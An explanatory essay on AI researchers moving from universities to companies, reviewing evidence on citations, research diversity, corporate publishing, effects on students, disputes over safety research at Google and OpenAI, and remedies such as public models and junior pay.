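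The US also has an unusually large technology sector, while the 2021 sample was international, and the two studies defined AI differently. The payroll figure is biased upward because some doctoral stipends never enter the unemployment insurance records, so those students are not counted on the academic side. The 3% is far too low as an estimate of the share of active AI researchers who work for companies, and the 68% is probably too high, since it includes people who may have given up research years ago.

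The rise in citation rank is easier to reconcile with the fall in output. Suppose Marta writes five papers a year at her university, with ten citations each, and two a year at the company, with 40 citations each. Her output falls by 60%, but her citations rise from 50 to 80. Her older university papers also keep collecting citations after she leaves. Movers who stop publishing drop out of the citation comparison, whereas Akcigit and colleagues record them as writing zero papers.

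Industry research as a whole shows a similar pattern. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of AI papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020, while the field has engaged with them more. In the 2025 follow-up, movers' work becomes less cited. That would also fit this pattern if most movers publish less work that gets cited while a few produce widely cited AI papers.

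## The warning about public-interest research

Jurowetzki and colleagues feared that the AI brain drain would weaken public-interest AI research, which is done independently of commercial aims and includes work on AI's risks and social effects. They argued that companies hire the most influential academics, who then work on problems that matter to the business, so the field as a whole does less work on fairness, safety and methods that need less data. They argued that this also makes it hard for governments to find experts who don't depend on the AI companies those governments want to regulate.

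Jurowetzki and colleagues measured only the first step, showing that highly cited academics were more likely to leave. For the other three, they relied on other people's work and on a dispute at Google that had begun two months before they posted the paper.

### Two disputes inside companies

Timnit Gebru co-led a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They warned that these models absorb prejudice from their huge training datasets, and that building them draws researchers away from approaches that need fewer resources. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions for staying, and her job ended that December.

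Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff in an email that the paper ignored relevant research and fell short of the company's standard for publication. By his account, Gebru had said she would leave if Google didn't meet her conditions, and Google accepted her resignation.

On either account, Google could block its own employees from publishing a paper about a technology it was developing. Quartz's *The dangers of letting Google lead AI research* points out that few other institutions in AI could pay for research that holds companies to account. The paper still came out at an academic conference in 2021. Google couldn't stop its first author, Emily Bender, from publishing it because she was a professor at the University of Washington, which is a good argument for keeping some experts outside companies.

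The second dispute came in October 2026, when OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had violated its rules on sensitive information. The three reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, although talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI denies that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

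These cases show that a company can end a researcher's job in the middle of a dispute about risks, and that outsiders may not be able to find out why. They can't show how often this happens, because researchers who quietly drop an awkward project don't make the news, and neither do those who publish criticism with their employer's approval. Universities also come under pressure. Sanders and Schneier note that American universities have lost large amounts of federal funding and face threats of investigation.

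### Whether company research is narrower

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, offer some of the best evidence on the second and third steps. The last two authors also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so the two studies are not fully independent. They collected AI preprints posted up to August 2020 and used an algorithm to sort the words in the abstracts into more than 550 topics. They then measured diversity in several ways, including the Rao-Stirling index. In its simplest form, one adds up the following product for every pair of topics:

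share of first topic × share of second topic × distance between them

Two topics are far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose a field has just two topics, with a distance of 0.8 between them. If each accounts for half the research, diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2. If one topic grows to 90% of the research, diversity falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.07.

On this index, the diversity of AI research rose after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Papers with company authors were less diverse than other papers on every measure used in the study. Companies concentrated on subjects such as recommendation systems, online advertising and the chips that run deep learning, while academics did more work on health, law and ethics.

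This fits the claim that companies' agendas follow their business. There is less support for the claim that public-interest topics are shrinking, because in the same data a group of topics that included ethics, education and health grew as a share of AI research. Older methods based on symbols and logic did decline, as we would expect if the warning were right. The evidence on safety is less clear, since companies did relatively more work than academics on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool an AI system.

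The difference between companies and universities is also not always clear. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest institutions, alongside Google and Microsoft, though these individual estimates are imprecise. Klinger and colleagues also compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how much each published. In 13 of the 18 versions of this analysis, the difference between companies and other organisations was not statistically significant. Persuading a professor to stay at Stanford might therefore do little to broaden the field.

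Companies could still influence what academics study. Papers with a company author averaged about 26 citations, compared with 14 for the rest, and a large gap remained after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic. However, they call their results descriptive and leave open whether researchers change subject when they move to industry. Answering that question would do the most to test the warning, because a company may simply hire people who already work on what it wants.

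*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* reports that mixed teams produced more novel but less cited papers when academics held the first and last places in the author list, which usually go to the people leading the work. Papers from teams led by industry researchers were less novel but more cited. Academics may therefore keep most of their originality when they work with a company, provided they stay in charge. But novelty doesn't measure public benefit, since a new way to target advertisements could also score well.

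### What companies still publish

Company research can serve the public only if companies release some of it. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) classified AI preprints by their authors' employers. The number of papers written entirely by industry researchers rose from 729 in 2021 to 2,594 in 2025. Purely academic papers rose from 5,241 to 18,335, and mixed ones from 2,528 to 7,441.

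Among papers with identifiable employers, the share with at least one company author fell from about 38% to 35%. The drop may not be real, because the authors couldn't classify more than a third of the 2025 papers, and their hand checks suggest that many of those were mixed. Poleg uses a different database in *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors* and finds company authors on a small minority of AI articles. Neither source suggests that companies have stopped publishing.

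But these totals combine all companies, so growth at hundreds of smaller firms could hide a decline at the few that build the most advanced models. They also don't show what a company leaves out of a paper. For *Publish or profit*, Hemmadi (2024) interviewed executives and researchers about this. Richard Socher, who runs the AI company You.com, said that all the major labs published constantly until ChatGPT showed how much money they could make by selling models. The software firm ServiceNow said it was less likely to publish on technology it was building into products, and that when it did publish, it replaced its own data with public data.

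Cohere, a Canadian AI company, released a multilingual model called Aya along with its training data, but it withholds some data and performance improvements from other work for business and safety reasons. Secrecy isn't always against the public interest. Some researchers, including the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, want to ban companies from openly releasing the most powerful models because criminals could use them.

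### Teaching and independent expertise

Professors also train people who go on to work elsewhere. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, examined what happened to students after AI professors left North American universities. They counted 211 professors who left fully or partially between 2004 and 2018, of whom 149 took industry jobs and 62 founded AI companies. These figures replace the 221 industry moves in the 2020 summary of their work.

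The estimated effect on students also shrank. When departures of tenured professors rose by one standard deviation, the number of AI founders among students graduating four to six years later fell by nearly 5%, rather than the 13% in the earlier summary. Those founders also raised about 20% less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect. Gofman and Jin think this is because those students had already enrolled and could learn something from the professor before the departure.

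They also tested other explanations. A general decline at the affected universities should also have reduced the number of other information technology start-ups, but that number didn't fall. A weak local economy is an unlikely cause, since 87% of the founders started their companies in a different city from their university. The loss of teaching therefore seems to matter, although its effect on the number of founders is modest. The same courses presumably train future regulators and independent researchers, but Gofman and Jin didn't count them.

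Accounts from 2026 suggest that departures have accelerated. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (Zhang Yaqi, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information, lists several. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said departures had risen sharply in 2026. He expects most colleagues who are on leave at AI labs to stay there, and admitted he would find it hard to give up a lab's resources and return to poorly equipped graduate students.

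The labs are also recruiting outside computer science. Google and Anthropic have hired three economists who will help produce research on AI and jobs for decision-makers in government and business, according to Jewish World Review. Lawmakers could end up relying on studies by companies with a stake in the findings. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving their own universities for the labs. Chandar and Frazier worry about expertise being concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower", where staff use models months ahead of anything the public has.

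Part of that problem would exist even if no professor ever left. Keeping experts in universities would preserve their independence, but the labs would still control their unreleased models, and academics without access to them would lack the information they need to judge the newest systems.

### The case for working at a company

Many AI researchers would say the warning undervalues what companies contribute. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and published it for anyone to use. In one set of notable language and vision models, industry teams produced 25 of 2022's state-of-the-art systems and academic teams produced two. Some of the people behind these advances might have achieved much less at a university that couldn't afford the necessary computers.

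A company job can also give researchers more freedom in some respects. In Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018), Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who was spending most of his time at Facebook, said researchers there chose their own topics, could publish results that reflected badly on the company and spent less time chasing grants. He also continued to advise students at Berkeley. Malik was working for Facebook when he said this, and commercial pressure on the labs has since intensified, but spending months on grant applications also limits a professor's freedom.

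Companies can also help academics who stay at universities. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) lists funding, datasets, engineers and technical problems that academics might not otherwise know about. Some researchers who leave also come back. Stanford gives tenured professors up to two years of unpaid private-sector leave in every seven, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). The dean of its business school worries about losing faculty to AI labs, while the school's head of communications says that ties to industry complement its mission.

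Safety researchers may have no substitute for working inside a lab. Employees can examine a model before its release, which outsiders usually can't do, and perhaps persuade colleagues to fix it. But the company can withdraw that access at any time, as OpenAI did when it fired the three researchers.

How far company research serves the public probably depends on who pays for the product and who it harms. Customers want reliable and secure systems, so companies have good reason to study how to build them, but less reason to study harm to people who aren't customers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* compares this to the pharmaceutical industry, where investment can neglect the needs of people on low incomes. The 2025 follow-up found that researchers' work becomes less novel after they move to companies, which is another reason not to leave all the research to companies.

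### Remedies and the causes they address

Jurowetzki and colleagues want governments to give academic researchers better equipment and more funding, and to promote their work, without trying to copy corporate infrastructure. These measures mainly address technology-push, and Gonzalez's comments suggest that academics do need better resources. But according to Sanders and Schneier, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, and no university system could spend nearly as much. Public computers would be enough for testing existing models or developing methods that need less data, but researchers who wanted to train the largest models would still leave.

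Klinger and colleagues also warn that governments want quick economic returns, so they are tempted to fund the methods that already work best. They add that officials know less than the applicants about which unfashionable ideas are promising, and could waste a lot of money on bad ones.

Sanders and Schneier think universities should refuse to compete with pay packages like the $250 million over four years that Meta reportedly offered one researcher. They would have universities raise doctoral stipends and postdocs' salaries instead, and limit the growth of pay for star professors. This addresses researcher-push, at least among junior staff, and is supported by the evidence on who leaves. The leavers in the payroll study were poorly paid on average, and having a conference paper accepted led mainly students and postdocs to move to top firms.

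The limit on top salaries is riskier because it could encourage senior professors to leave, and in Gofman and Jin's data only the departures of tenured professors had a clear effect on students. A university might reasonably raise junior pay without adopting the limit.

Sanders and Schneier also want universities to promote academics for public work, such as advising governments or maintaining free software, and to protect them from corporate and political interference. These changes would appeal to people who care about independence and would cost far less than competing with companies on salary.

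Their example of public AI is Apertus, a language model built by Switzerland's two federal universities, in Zurich and Lausanne, with the country's supercomputing centre. The developers released its code, its training data and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They wanted a trustworthy model that industry and public administration could use, and did not try to match the leading labs. Apertus gives academics a large model that they can inspect completely, which partly addresses technology-push. Even if it kept no researchers in academia, it would still give the public an alternative to commercial models.

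None of these proposals does much to reduce industry-pull. Better equipment and training might even make academics more attractive to recruiters. Facebook promoted dual affiliation, in which professors divide their time between a company and a university. This preserves some teaching, but professors paid by a company are no longer independent critics of it.

If the main concern is regulation, governments could act more directly by hiring their own technical experts and requiring companies to give outside researchers access to their models. Klinger and colleagues suggest penalising companies for AI failures, environmental harm and heavy use of personal data. That would give researchers a commercial reason to pursue methods that are safer and need less data, wherever they worked.
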